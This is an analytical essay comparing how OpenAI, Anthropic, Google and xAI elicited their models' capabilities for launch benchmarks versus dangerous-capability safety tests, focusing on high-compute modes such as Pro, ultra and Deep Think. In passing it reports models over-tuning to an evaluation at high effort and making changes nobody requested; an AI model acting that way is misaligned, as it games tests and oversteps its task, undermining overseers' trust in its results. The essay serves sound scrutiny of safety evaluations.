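The hands-on knowledge questions are the same multiple-choice set that OpenAI used for GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that three ordinary models, including GPT-5.5, scored below the expert baseline "when we exclude refusals". It added that GPT-5.5 Pro had scored just above the baseline, but marked that result "not pictured", so anyone who read only the chart would have missed it. OpenAI disclosed the number, so leaving it off the chart is a fault of presentation.

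The gain over the baseline is also well within chance. The set has only 60 questions, so 81.67% is 49 correct answers against the baseline's 48, and the standard error of a score near 80% is about five points.

How OpenAI counted refusals mattered at least as much as the Pro setting. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), the highest-scoring new model, GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 84.1% on this test when refusals counted as correct, and GPT-5.5 had scored higher. Under that rule, ordinary GPT-5.5 also beat the baseline. OpenAI suspected that the test had become too easy to separate the newest models. If the Pro figure of 81.67% gives no credit for refusals, Pro was the only one of the four models to beat the baseline without that credit.

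The biochemistry result is more informative about what a Pro mode can do. The test covers general skills, such as predicting chemical structures and reaction products, which OpenAI considers correlated with biological risk but not direct contributors to it. GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and switching GPT-5.5 to Pro added another 6.94 points, about five times as much.

OpenAI had decided beforehand that a 30% rise between models would call for further investigation. It calculated the rise in percentage points, so Pro would have needed a score of about 61% to reach the trigger. The score rose only from 30.97% to 39.26%, but in relative terms that is a 27% increase, close to the threshold. A trigger like this should specify whether it means percentage points or a relative increase.

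Neither result mattered much, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and had applied the corresponding safeguards. A Pro score above the expert baseline only confirmed that decision. The results would have mattered more for a model that OpenAI was about to declare below High, because a score of 81.67% would have been evidence against doing so.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reasonably skipped Pro on a set of hacking contests because ordinary GPT-5.5 already scored close to the maximum, but it did run Pro on a test of attacks on web applications. It discussed no Pro result for AI self-improvement, even though that was the field where it ruled out the High level.

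### Ultra, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI began selling two settings above the normal effort levels of its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), subscribers to the higher plans could choose Sol Pro for complex questions in ChatGPT. The other setting, "ultra", was for longer projects. By default, it coordinated four agents working in parallel, each a copy of the model that used tools and carried out its own part of the task.

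OpenAI advertised separate ultra scores on three benchmarks. On BrowseComp, Sol scored 90.4% and ultra 92.2%, but the announcement's text credits "GPT‑5.6 Sol" with the 92.2%, and only the table shows that this was ultra's four-agent score. Sol would have led the competitors in the table with either score, but the wording made its lead look larger.

One of the three was SEC-Bench Pro, a hacking benchmark in which a model is given the source code of a browser's JavaScript engine and has to find a flaw and write a program that triggers it. Sol scored 71.2% and ultra 74.3%. The GPT-5.6 system card also covers this benchmark, but reports the success rate of single attempts against the number of tokens used. The text of the card doesn't mention ultra or Sol Pro.

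OpenAI used stronger elicitation for the launch claim than for the matching safety result, on the same benchmark and model. The three-point gap did not affect any rating, because OpenAI used SEC-Bench Pro for information only and set no capability threshold for it. OpenAI based its claim that Sol was below Critical in cybersecurity on a different test, in which a high-compute set-up could pursue many lines of attack in parallel.

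In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI improved on earlier cards by replacing the single score for many tests with a curve that shows how performance changes with reasoning effort. Readers can see whether a score has levelled off or is still rising at the highest effort tested. However, the curves only cover one agent thinking for longer, so they don't show what four agents working in parallel would achieve together.

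OpenAI again ruled out the High level for AI self-improvement. One of its tests, MLE-Bench Revised, consists of 72 machine learning problems. OpenAI first used extra compute, through what it calls a test-time compute harness, to produce a set of strong solutions. It then had the models under test work without the harness and ranked their solutions against the strong ones. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark that is hard to max out, but the scores are not an upper bound on what the models could do with the harness.

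OpenAI also used a stronger model as a proxy for weaker ones, which is safer. It tested Sol for Critical cyber capability and applied the negative result to the smaller models Terra and Luna because they were weaker on related tests. If the strongest model can't do something, weaker ones probably can't either. But there are exceptions. Terra scored 14.5% and Sol only 9.69% on a task that involved speeding up the training of a small language model. Extending a result from ordinary Sol to Sol Pro is riskier because the untested system is stronger.

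When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it offered GPT-6 Astra Pro on its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. The launch tables have no separate column for Pro, only one for Astra that gives the best score at any effort level. Unlike with GPT-5.4, OpenAI therefore advertised no Pro score to compare with a safety result. Unless the effort levels OpenAI tried included Pro, customers on those plans could buy a stronger system than the one in the tables.

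### When an ordinary result can stand in for Pro

As with the o1 checkpoint, a rule-out claim based on the weaker version needs a margin larger than the stronger version's gain. OpenAI's practice is easiest to defend when both modes use the same model, when users could build something like Pro anyway, and when the gain is small compared with the distance to the threshold.

OpenAI says that Pro and the ordinary mode share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outsiders can't inspect the weights, but the critics came to accept this as probable. Sharing weights avoids the main problem of the o1 case, in which OpenAI trained the model further after testing it, but it doesn't make the scores equal. On ARC-AGI-1, extra samples alone had raised the score of the December 2024 version of o3 by almost 12 points.

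A commenter under *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* gave the best defence of OpenAI's practice. Before releasing a model, a developer should make sure that it is safe even inside a scaffold built by someone malicious. Anyone can build one that asks the ordinary model the same question many times and has another model choose the best answer. If the ordinary model is safe inside scaffolds like these, it is also safe inside OpenAI's own.

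The commenter admitted that a homemade version would be imperfect. OpenAI's API hides the model's reasoning, so an outside selector has access only to the answers. Asking for a summary of the reasoning with each answer would partly fix this. Building a homemade version has been easier since July 2026 because the API includes a trial feature for running several agents at once, which OpenAI tells developers they can use to build "ultra-like experiences".

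This defence shows that selling Pro adds little danger once the ordinary model is on sale, but not that OpenAI has measured the danger of either. If attackers can build something close to Pro, a test of the ordinary model has to include a scaffold of that strength to count as an upper bound.

Some tests come close to doing so already. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 on hacking contests, it counted a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. A Pro mode that picks one of up to 12 such attempts could not beat that score, though one that makes more attempts or merges them could. A Pro mode of either kind could beat the score on a biology test that grades one answer per question, so OpenAI's decision to single out biology for Pro testing makes sense for this reason as well as the ones it gave.

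OpenAI has published both ordinary and high-compute scores for only a few tests. The last column shows the gain from the extra compute as a share of the gap between the ordinary score and 100%.

| Test | Model and setting | Ordinary | With parallel compute | Gain (points) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | GPT-5.5 Pro | 32.32% | 39.26% | 6.94 | 10% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 71.2% | 74.3% | 3.1 | 11% |
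| BrowseComp | GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 90.4% | 92.2% | 1.8 | 19% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 88.8% | 91.9% | 3.1 | 28% |

These gains are modest, which supports OpenAI. But four results can't establish a general limit, and the gain probably varies from test to test. Suppose a system answers two-option questions by majority vote over five independent runs. Voting raises accuracy from 60% to 68% on a question the model usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on one it usually gets wrong. The overall gain depends on the mix of questions, so a gain measured on biochemistry can't simply be added to a score on virology.

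More computing power can even lower a score. On a task in which GPT-5.6 and earlier models had to improve another language model, OpenAI found that higher effort sometimes led them to tune too narrowly to the test, which hurt their results. Other changes can affect scores more than the parallel setting does. In its September tables, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, almost five points above the ultra score from July. The benchmark's maintainers had added new tasks, which may explain part of the increase.

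OpenAI's rule of testing Pro when a model is near a threshold is reasonable if OpenAI knows how near the model is. It has numbers to judge this by in biology, but for AI self-improvement it defines High in words, as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. In April 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching that level. Its tests gave this claim mixed support. On 20 problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team by at least a day, the best of the models tested solved only 5.8%. On debugging real research experiments, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, and it isn't obvious how far that is from a capable engineer's performance.

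The distance then shrank quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68.3% on the debugging test in July, and in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, less than seven months after dismissing that possibility for GPT-5.5. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol is still rated below High. Proxy results matter more for the self-improvement rating than in biology, where OpenAI has applied High safeguards to its flagship models since GPT-5.

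In biology, the open question is now whether models reach the Critical level, where they could help experts create dangerous new pathogens or carry out the whole process themselves. The thresholds are provisional. Between April and July 2026, partly after surveying experts, OpenAI lowered the level of concern on a protein-binding test from 50% to 30% and raised it on a DNA design test from 80% to 90%. A comfortable margin in one system card can therefore shrink in the next even if the model hasn't changed.

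GPT-5.6 Sol's published result closest to its threshold was on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells package. The model receives 5,000 labelled examples, a graphics processor, a programming environment and web search. It then predicts scores for 1,000 new sequences, and OpenAI measures how closely its ranking matches the laboratory results. Sol scored 0.529, below the threshold of 0.600 and almost the same as GPT-5.5's 0.528. This suggests that general improvements don't help much on this task. Parallel compute might still help, because several agents could try different methods and combine their predictions, which is a standard way to make predictions more accurate.

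Cost is a poor reason to leave that question open. The accidental LAB-Bench run cost $6,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks as it prepared GPT-5.6 for release.

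## Claude's SWE-bench scores at launch and in the safety report

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025, it used SWE-bench Verified both to advertise the models and to test how close they were to a dangerous level of autonomy. The launch and safety scores can be compared more closely than those for OpenAI's o1 or its Pro modes, because they share a benchmark and, as far as the documents show, come from the same released models. The main known differences are the number of attempts and the choice of problems.

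SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues, mostly bugs, from 12 open-source Python projects. As Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains, the model receives a project's code and a description of the issue, and must change the code to resolve it. Unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, then determine whether the fix works. Three software developers reviewed each problem before it entered the set, but Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems still contain errors.

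### The two launch scores

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports an ordinary SWE-bench score and a "high compute" score for each model. Opus 4 scored 72.5% and 79.4%, and the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% and 80.2%.

For the ordinary scores, the models had a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They did not use extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it answers. In an example Anthropic had published earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used similar tools to write a script that reproduced the bug, edit the code, rerun the script to check the fix and submit after 12 steps. Some other problems took it more than 100 turns, and on some it ran out of space in its context window before it finished.

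In the high-compute method, Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each problem in parallel and discarded any that failed the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then picked the best of the remaining attempts. This is best-of-n with a filter, but Anthropic didn't publish n. The method did not use the hidden tests that decide the score. An attempt can pass the regression tests without fixing the bug, so the method relied heavily on the scoring model to pick one that did fix it.

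*Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* (2025), an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, called the presentation "arguably misleading" because customers could not use the version behind the higher scores. It argued that developers should publish such scores only if they sell the mode, and should otherwise compare every company's peak scores or group models by compute per question. Because the scoring model chose an answer without knowing which one was right, Interconnects also thought the method would be useful to customers, which a pass@10 score would not have shown.

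### The safety test

The autonomy section of the system card that Anthropic published with the models covers the danger that a model could do large amounts of AI research by itself. Anthropic tracked three levels of this ability. The lowest, which it called a checkpoint, was carrying out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The next was fully replacing an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely.

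As a test for the checkpoint, Anthropic used the 42 valid SWE-bench problems that would take a software engineer more than an hour, by the benchmark's estimates. It set the threshold at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. Opus 4 solved 16.6 problems on average and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, both below the 21 needed for half the set.

It is less clear which scaffold the models used. For the autonomy tests as a group, Anthropic wrote that the model had "access to various tools" and that staff studied its failures and rewrote the prompts to address them. Staff also tried different prompt lengths, self-reflection and external memory. Anthropic did not say which of these applied to the 42 problems, or whether extended thinking was on.

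The safety report averages over ten runs, which measures pass@1 more precisely but does not count a task as solved just because one of the ten tries succeeded. For its highest launch score, Anthropic gave the model several attempts at each task and submitted the best one it could identify. So Anthropic used stronger elicitation for that score than for its safety score on the same benchmark.

### What it would have taken to cross the threshold

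Anthropic did not publish a high-compute score for the 42 problems. The launch scores give a rough idea of what it might have been, but the following arithmetic is only an illustration.

On the full benchmark, the high-compute method raised Opus 4's average from 362.5 problems to 397, a gain of 34.5. On the hard problems, Opus 4 was 4.4 short of 21. Whether the high-compute method would have brought it to 21 depends on how the gain carries over to harder problems. The method could raise the pass rate by the same number of percentage points, or it could solve the same share of the problems Opus 4 otherwise fails.

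| | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch score | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| High-compute launch score | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| Share of failures that high compute rescued | 25% | 27% |
| Hard problems solved in the safety test, of 42 | 16.6 | 15.4 |
| Share of hard failures it would have to rescue to reach 21 | 17% | 21% |
| Hard problems solved if the gain in points is the same | 19.5 | 18.6 |
| Hard problems solved if the share of failures rescued is the same | 23.0 | 22.7 |

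Both models stay below the threshold under the first assumption and cross it under the second. Opus 4 would cross it only if its failures on hard problems were at least about 70% as easy to turn into successes as its average failure.

Whether they were depends on the success rate on each problem, which Anthropic did not publish. If Opus 4 had a 40% chance on each of the 42 problems, it would have solved about 27 with two attempts and a perfect selector. If it always solved the same 16 or 17 and never solved the others, more attempts would not have helped. The actual success rates are presumably somewhere between these two cases. Hard problems probably include more that the model never solves, but also fewer that it always solves.

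Anthropic could answer much of this from data it already has. It ran Opus 4 ten times on each of the 42 problems, so it can count how many the model solved at least once. If the count was 20, Opus 4 could not have crossed the threshold with any scoring model choosing among those ten attempts. If it was 30, the result would have depended on the scoring model, which may be less reliable on hard problems because their fixes tend to be longer and more complicated.

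The scaffold adds another uncertainty. If the safety test included self-reflection and refined prompts, the model would already have caught some of its own mistakes, so parallel attempts might have added less than they did at launch. If the safety scaffold was weaker than the one used at launch, the ordinary safety score was already too low. Scaffolds matter on this benchmark. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly.

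### Whether the average was the right score

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for using the average. The threshold was meant to detect a model that could "reliably complete" most tasks of two to eight hours, and a model that succeeds once in ten tries is not reliable. The test was also easier than those tasks, since some of its 42 problems take little more than an hour. A model that fails half of the 42 is unlikely to be reliable on longer tasks.

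But the same card's reasoning about biology implies that repeated attempts should count for more in software. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not check which answers were right. Software fixes are easier to check, since a project's own tests catch some of the bad ones. Anthropic had just shown at launch that an automatic selector could use extra attempts to raise the SWE-bench score by about seven percentage points.

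It also matters little for this danger that customers could not buy the high-compute mode. Anthropic was worried about models speeding up AI research, which would happen first at an AI company. Anthropic had the scoring model and the computing power to run many attempts, so the relevant set-up to test was the strongest one its own staff could use. I therefore count the missing high-compute run as a real gap in the safety test, though an easy one to fill.

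### What else the decision rested on

The hard subset of SWE-bench was one of two checkpoint tests. In the other, from METR, the model had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had set the threshold at success in 20% of trials. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29, so both crossed it. Anthropic declared the test saturated, meaning too easy to rule anything out. The SWE-bench subset was then the only checkpoint test that either model was still failing.

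Crossing the checkpoint would have had limited consequences. Anthropic's safeguards come in AI Safety Levels (ASL), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic aimed to have met the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. It was already releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological and other unconventional weapons, so a higher SWE-bench score would have changed nothing for that model. A higher score could have mattered more for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 standard. A high-compute run might have put Sonnet 4 above the threshold on both checkpoint tests.

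The more serious claim was that neither model could replace an entry-level researcher, which would have called for ASL-4 safeguards. Anthropic did not rely on SWE-bench for this. It used harder research tasks and the opinions of its staff:

- On most of the tasks in a first suite, Opus 4 remained below the threshold in at least the hardest version. Its best run made a piece of machine learning code 72.65 times faster, for example, against a top threshold of 100 times.
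- On a second suite of small research projects, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, against a threshold of 0.6.
- None of four researchers who spent over two hours testing Opus 4 on their own work thought it could fully replace a junior colleague.

Anthropic often scored the first suite generously, reporting the best run on several tasks. The second suite shows a weakness in elicitation. Both new models scored below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.440), and Anthropic thought this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts and configuration mainly for the older model. But better prompts would have had to raise Opus 4's score by about 70% to reach the threshold, and a gain that large is hard to believe given the researchers' unanimous view. The ASL-4 rule-out was much better supported than the SWE-bench result.

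### How the hard subset lost its use

Two later Opus models show how quickly the margin disappeared.

| | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 5 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, ordinary score | 72.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% |
| Hard subset | 16.6 of 42 (40%) | 21 of 45 (47%) | Not reported |
| Problems needed to reach 50% | 4.4 more | 1.5 more | None, by arithmetic |

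Anthropic began including launch scores in the system card with Opus 4.5, explaining that many capability tests also bear on safety. The previous five cards had no capabilities section. The Opus 4.5 card therefore contains both SWE-bench results, along with the settings for the launch score, which was averaged over five trials with a 200,000-token context window and the default high effort level. The model scored slightly higher without extended thinking (80.9%) than with it (80.6%), so extended thinking probably made little difference to the safety result either.

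Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the hard problems, which had grown in number to 45. The threshold was still 50% over ten trials. If parallel attempts had added as many points as they did for Opus 4, the model would have solved about 24 and passed the threshold. On either of the two assumptions, the gap between ordinary and high-compute elicitation was by then larger than the model's margin below the threshold. Anthropic described the model as just below saturation on this test and wrote that Opus 4.5 had "roughly reached" Anthropic's thresholds for a straightforward ASL-4 rule-out. On the second research suite, the model scored 0.604 against the threshold of 0.6.

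The rule-out now depended on people's judgement. Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff who used the model heavily. Half reported that it had at least doubled their productivity, but none believed it could fully replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic added that models with "highly effective scaffolding" might not be very far from that level.

The capability section of the same card reports how much a scaffold added on an internal test of difficult web searches. Opus 4.5 scored 74.8% alone, 87.0% when it directed copies of a small Claude model and 92.3% when it directed copies of itself. Searching is easy to divide among helpers and research is probably harder, so a scaffold may add less to research. But the 17.5-point gain is far larger than the 0.4 points by which a score crossed the second suite's threshold, and it supports Anthropic's warning about scaffolds.

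Anthropic had stopped reporting the hard subset by the time it released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The model's launch score of 96.0% shows why. Opus 5 failed an average of 20 of the 500 problems. Even if all 20 were among the 45 hard ones, it would still have solved 25 of those, or 56%, which crosses the old threshold without any special method.

The research tasks had lost their use too. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two, and Anthropic kept publishing results only so that readers could compare models. It replaced them with three kinds of evidence:

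- Staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially senior ones.
- An index that combines many benchmark scores into one number put Opus 5 at 162.1, level with Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3, and Anthropic saw no sign of a further acceleration in progress.
- Internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress over a sustained period.

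Anthropic had used the same approach for Mythos 5. Its advantage over a fixed test is that employees who use a model every day will try many prompts, tools and scaffolds, and have a strong incentive to get good work out of it. But outsiders can't check the settings or rerun the test, and Anthropic publishes only a limited part of its internal measures, for competitive reasons. The index is easier to follow, but it tracks the pace of progress and doesn't set an upper limit on what a model could do in a better scaffold.

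### Settings within the Opus 5 card

The Opus 5 card covers capability and safety tests at length, so readers can compare their settings even though the two kinds of test no longer share a benchmark.

| Setting | Capability tests | Tests related to novel biological weapons | AI research tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Final model with safeguards | Best score from several checkpoints, including a helpful-only model | An earlier checkpoint |
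| Effort level | Maximum, as a rule | Not given | Not given |
| Attempts | Average of 5, as a rule | 8, judged mainly on the average | Best run on some tasks, average on others |
| Token limit | Up to 1 million at a time, and up to 10 million in total for web searches | 1–2 million in total | Not given |
| Scaffold | Varies, with several agents on some tests | Programming tools and a graphics processor, with 2–24 hours of tool use | "Standard scaffold" on one task |

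Neither the capability benchmarks nor the biology tests had stronger elicitation in every respect. The biology tests had an advantage in the model versions used, because Anthropic ran them on several checkpoints and a helpful-only model and reported the highest score on each test. The capability scores come from the finished product, whose safeguards sometimes interfere. On a test of command-line work, the safeguards blocked 5% of requests to Opus 5, and an older model answered those.

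The capability tests had the larger budgets. For a chart of web-search results, Anthropic let Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens per question at an unreleased effort setting. On a test of rebuilding programs from scratch, it let the model continue its work through five sessions, each with up to a million new tokens, and the score rose from 83% to 93%. It also tested groups of agents on both benchmarks. The biology and AI research results include no multi-agent runs, though a well-funded team in either field could easily run several agents at once.

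The biology tests use different tasks, some of which may not need more than two million tokens, so the different budgets don't prove that the tests were too weak. Anthropic varied the conditions on one biology test, which involves designing RNA sequences. It gave the model graded reports from eight earlier attempts, twice as many tokens, and 24 hours of tool use instead of two. Opus 5 then scored slightly behind Mythos 5 on most measures, although it had matched or beaten Mythos 5 on several of them under the ordinary conditions. The ranking of models on a safety test can therefore change with the budget.

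The AI research evaluations are weaker on the version tested, because the results come from an earlier checkpoint that Anthropic assessed as representative of the final model. OpenAI used the same kind of proxy result for o1, but Anthropic disclosed this at the top of the section, and less depended on the results because these tasks no longer decided the rating.

Opus 5 scored best on FrontierCode, a benchmark of software tasks, at medium effort rather than maximum effort. At higher effort, it tended to make changes nobody had asked for, which the graders penalised. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost performance, and concluded that the problem was "not primarily a model limitation".

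In the biology section, Anthropic treated a similar habit as a limitation. Opus 5 matched or slightly outperformed Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, but Anthropic judged it less capable of developing novel weapons. Part of the evidence was a small experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that bind one target but not a near-identical one. Mythos 5 produced all 30. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 tried twice, once at high effort and once at maximum. One run produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, because the model kept getting stuck checking its own work.

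Although Anthropic had tried to fix unrequested edits on FrontierCode with a prompt, it reported no similar attempt to stop the endless self-checking here. Self-checking may be harder to fix, and Anthropic wrote that even experts find it difficult to get the most scientific help out of a model. But an attacker who saw the model waste hours on checks would probably tell it to stop. Anthropic used the experiment to support a rule-out claim, but two runs of an early checkpoint without a corrective instruction are weak evidence that Opus 5 lacks the ability.

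## The highest-compute modes of Gemini and Grok

Google and xAI also sell modes that use extra computing power on each answer. Google's is called Deep Think, and xAI's is Grok 4 Heavy, launched in July 2025. Google tested three successive versions of Deep Think for dangerous capabilities, but it published far less about the second and third than about the first. xAI's documents make it harder to match the system it advertised with the one it tested.

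| Mode | Launch scores | Published safety results for that mode | Date published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Humanity's Last Exam 34.8%, AIME 2025 99.2% | Full report with scores | 1 August 2025, at release |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Humanity's Last Exam 41.0%, ARC-AGI-2 45.1% | One sentence, no scores | Undated line in a card from November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | Humanity's Last Exam 48.4%, ARC-AGI-2 84.6% | Short summary for each risk, few scores | February 2026, after release |
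| Grok 4 Heavy | Humanity's Last Exam 50.7% (text questions only, with tools) | Card for "Grok 4", with no mention of Heavy in its opening description | 20 August 2025, the month after release |

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Deep Think beat the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 to 29 percentage points on the four benchmarks in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). On Humanity's Last Exam, it scored 34.8% against Pro's 21.6%. These gains are larger than the two to seven points that OpenAI's parallel settings added in the few published comparisons. Parallel reasoning may not account for all of the difference, because Google also gave Deep Think extra training on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems.

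Google compared Deep Think, its highest-compute mode, with the ordinary versions of o3 and Grok 4, which was unfair because OpenAI and xAI already sold stronger modes. Google said it compared only results obtained without extra tools. The comparison was generous to the other models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, where their scores were the best of 32 attempts and Deep Think had only one.

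Google's safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, sets capability thresholds called critical capability levels. Each level has a lower alert threshold, meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think because of what it called "exceptional differences" from earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro models.

In some respects, elicitation was stronger than at launch. Google tested the model without the safeguards it later added against weapons misuse. On the hardest tasks in one hacking benchmark, Deep Think had 50 attempts and needed only one success. On machine learning research tasks, it had at least 20 attempts.

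Even so, most of the safety scores rose much less than the launch scores. Deep Think solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty hacking challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones, and Google did not consider this a substantial improvement on earlier models. It performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the research tasks, better on some and worse on others. A mode built to reason about a hard question may help less when the model has to take many steps and respond to the results.

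Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were the exception. Deep Think scored higher than any previous Gemini model on the multiple-choice tests. Fifteen experts, seven of them from outside Google, also tried to get its help with specific attack scenarios, and they estimated that it gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack. Google concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and could not rule out that it had also reached the capability threshold. Google released the mode with additional safeguards, including filters and monitoring for misuse.

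This is the best evidence in either company's record for testing the strongest mode separately. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Deep Think was the first Gemini model to reach that alert threshold. Google would have missed the warning if it had used the ordinary model's results in place of Deep Think's, as OpenAI does for most tests of its Pro modes. However, Google added the in-depth work with experts to its usual tests and named it as one of the two main reasons for the alert. Some of the change may therefore have come from more thorough testing rather than a more dangerous model.

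By November 2025, Google had completed further analysis and concluded that Deep Think was below the capability threshold, but it gave no details. It had also revised its framework in September to put more weight on expected real-world harm. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on one set of biology tasks. The change in status therefore doesn't mean that the newer model was less capable.

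Google tested a preliminary version of Deep Think with a slightly different prompt from the released version, and later changed the serving set-up to handle long outputs better. The serving change could matter for long hacking or research tasks, where an output that fails halfway counts as a failure. Google believed neither change meaningfully affected its assessment, but did not publish a comparison.

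A slower version of Deep Think had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad, while the public version reached bronze. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* explains that the slower version took hours over its problems and was available only to a select group of mathematicians and researchers. Google's card has no separate safety results for that version. Limited access reduces the risk of misuse, but the tests on the public version don't put an upper bound on what Google's strongest system could do.

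### Gemini 3 and a one-sentence result

Google advertised Gemini 3 Deep Think before customers could use it. In November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported that the mode scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 93.8% on GPQA Diamond and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution. Google gave safety testers access first, then released the mode to Ultra subscribers on 4 December.

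The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think scored 14 points higher but used about 100 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

The November framework report covers Gemini 3 Pro but not its Deep Think mode, and mentions only the Gemini 2.5 version of Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that dangerous capability evaluations in Deep Think mode "yielded results consistent with the original Gemini 3 Pro assessment". The word "original" suggests that Google added this line later, perhaps for the December release, but the line has no date.

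"Consistent" could mean that the scores were almost the same, or only that they led to the same conclusion. The difference matters most in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges. Google judged it to be below the capability threshold because it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish. If Deep Think had solved two or three of those, Google might still have called the result consistent, but outside readers would want to know that it had solved some.

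### The February 2026 upgrade

In February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced what the company called a major upgrade to the mode. Deep Think's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 45.1% to 84.6%, and it reached 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported a rating of 3,455 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, compared with 2,512 for the Gemini 3 Pro preview. On MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, Deep Think and the preview were only half a point apart.

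*Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* describes the scores as pass@1 at default sampling settings. This doesn't imply low compute, because Deep Think is a parallel mode. Google scored one submitted answer, but Deep Think may have followed many lines of reasoning to produce it.

Google published no safety results with the upgrade, even though it was offering Deep Think to selected researchers and companies through its API for the first time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether he had missed the system card, and said it seemed "nuts" that Google hadn't produced one after such a jump in capabilities. He also worried that companies have an incentive to publish nothing, because disclosing risks attracts scrutiny they might otherwise escape.

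Mowshowitz reported Google's answer in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. After correcting its first statement, Google said that the upgrade's extra capability did not trigger its framework's requirements, but that it had done additional safety testing anyway and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but said that both the delay and the claim that the tests were optional were unacceptable.

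Google's position seems inconsistent with its own procedure. In the November report, Google promised a further risk assessment if a later version showed "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and it listed automated benchmarks as one way to detect this. A score that almost doubles on a leading reasoning benchmark looks like a material increase. Google could reply that Gemini 3 Pro was below most of the alert thresholds, which it sets low enough to cover models developed before the next round of tests, but Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the threshold for cybersecurity.

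Google had been late with documentation before. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and had described one as "forthcoming" a week earlier. British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

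Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, answered the critics by pointing out that outsiders can build such scaffolds themselves. A commenter later made a similar argument in defense of OpenAI's Pro modes. Brown wanted developers to measure what a model can do with, say, $1,000 of computing and a really good scaffold. If they had done that for Gemini 3 Pro, releasing Deep Think would probably have made little difference to safety.

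Mowshowitz replied that if Google's scaffold was better than what outsiders could build, it needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully is much of the difficulty, so a product that does this for its users gives an attacker something new.

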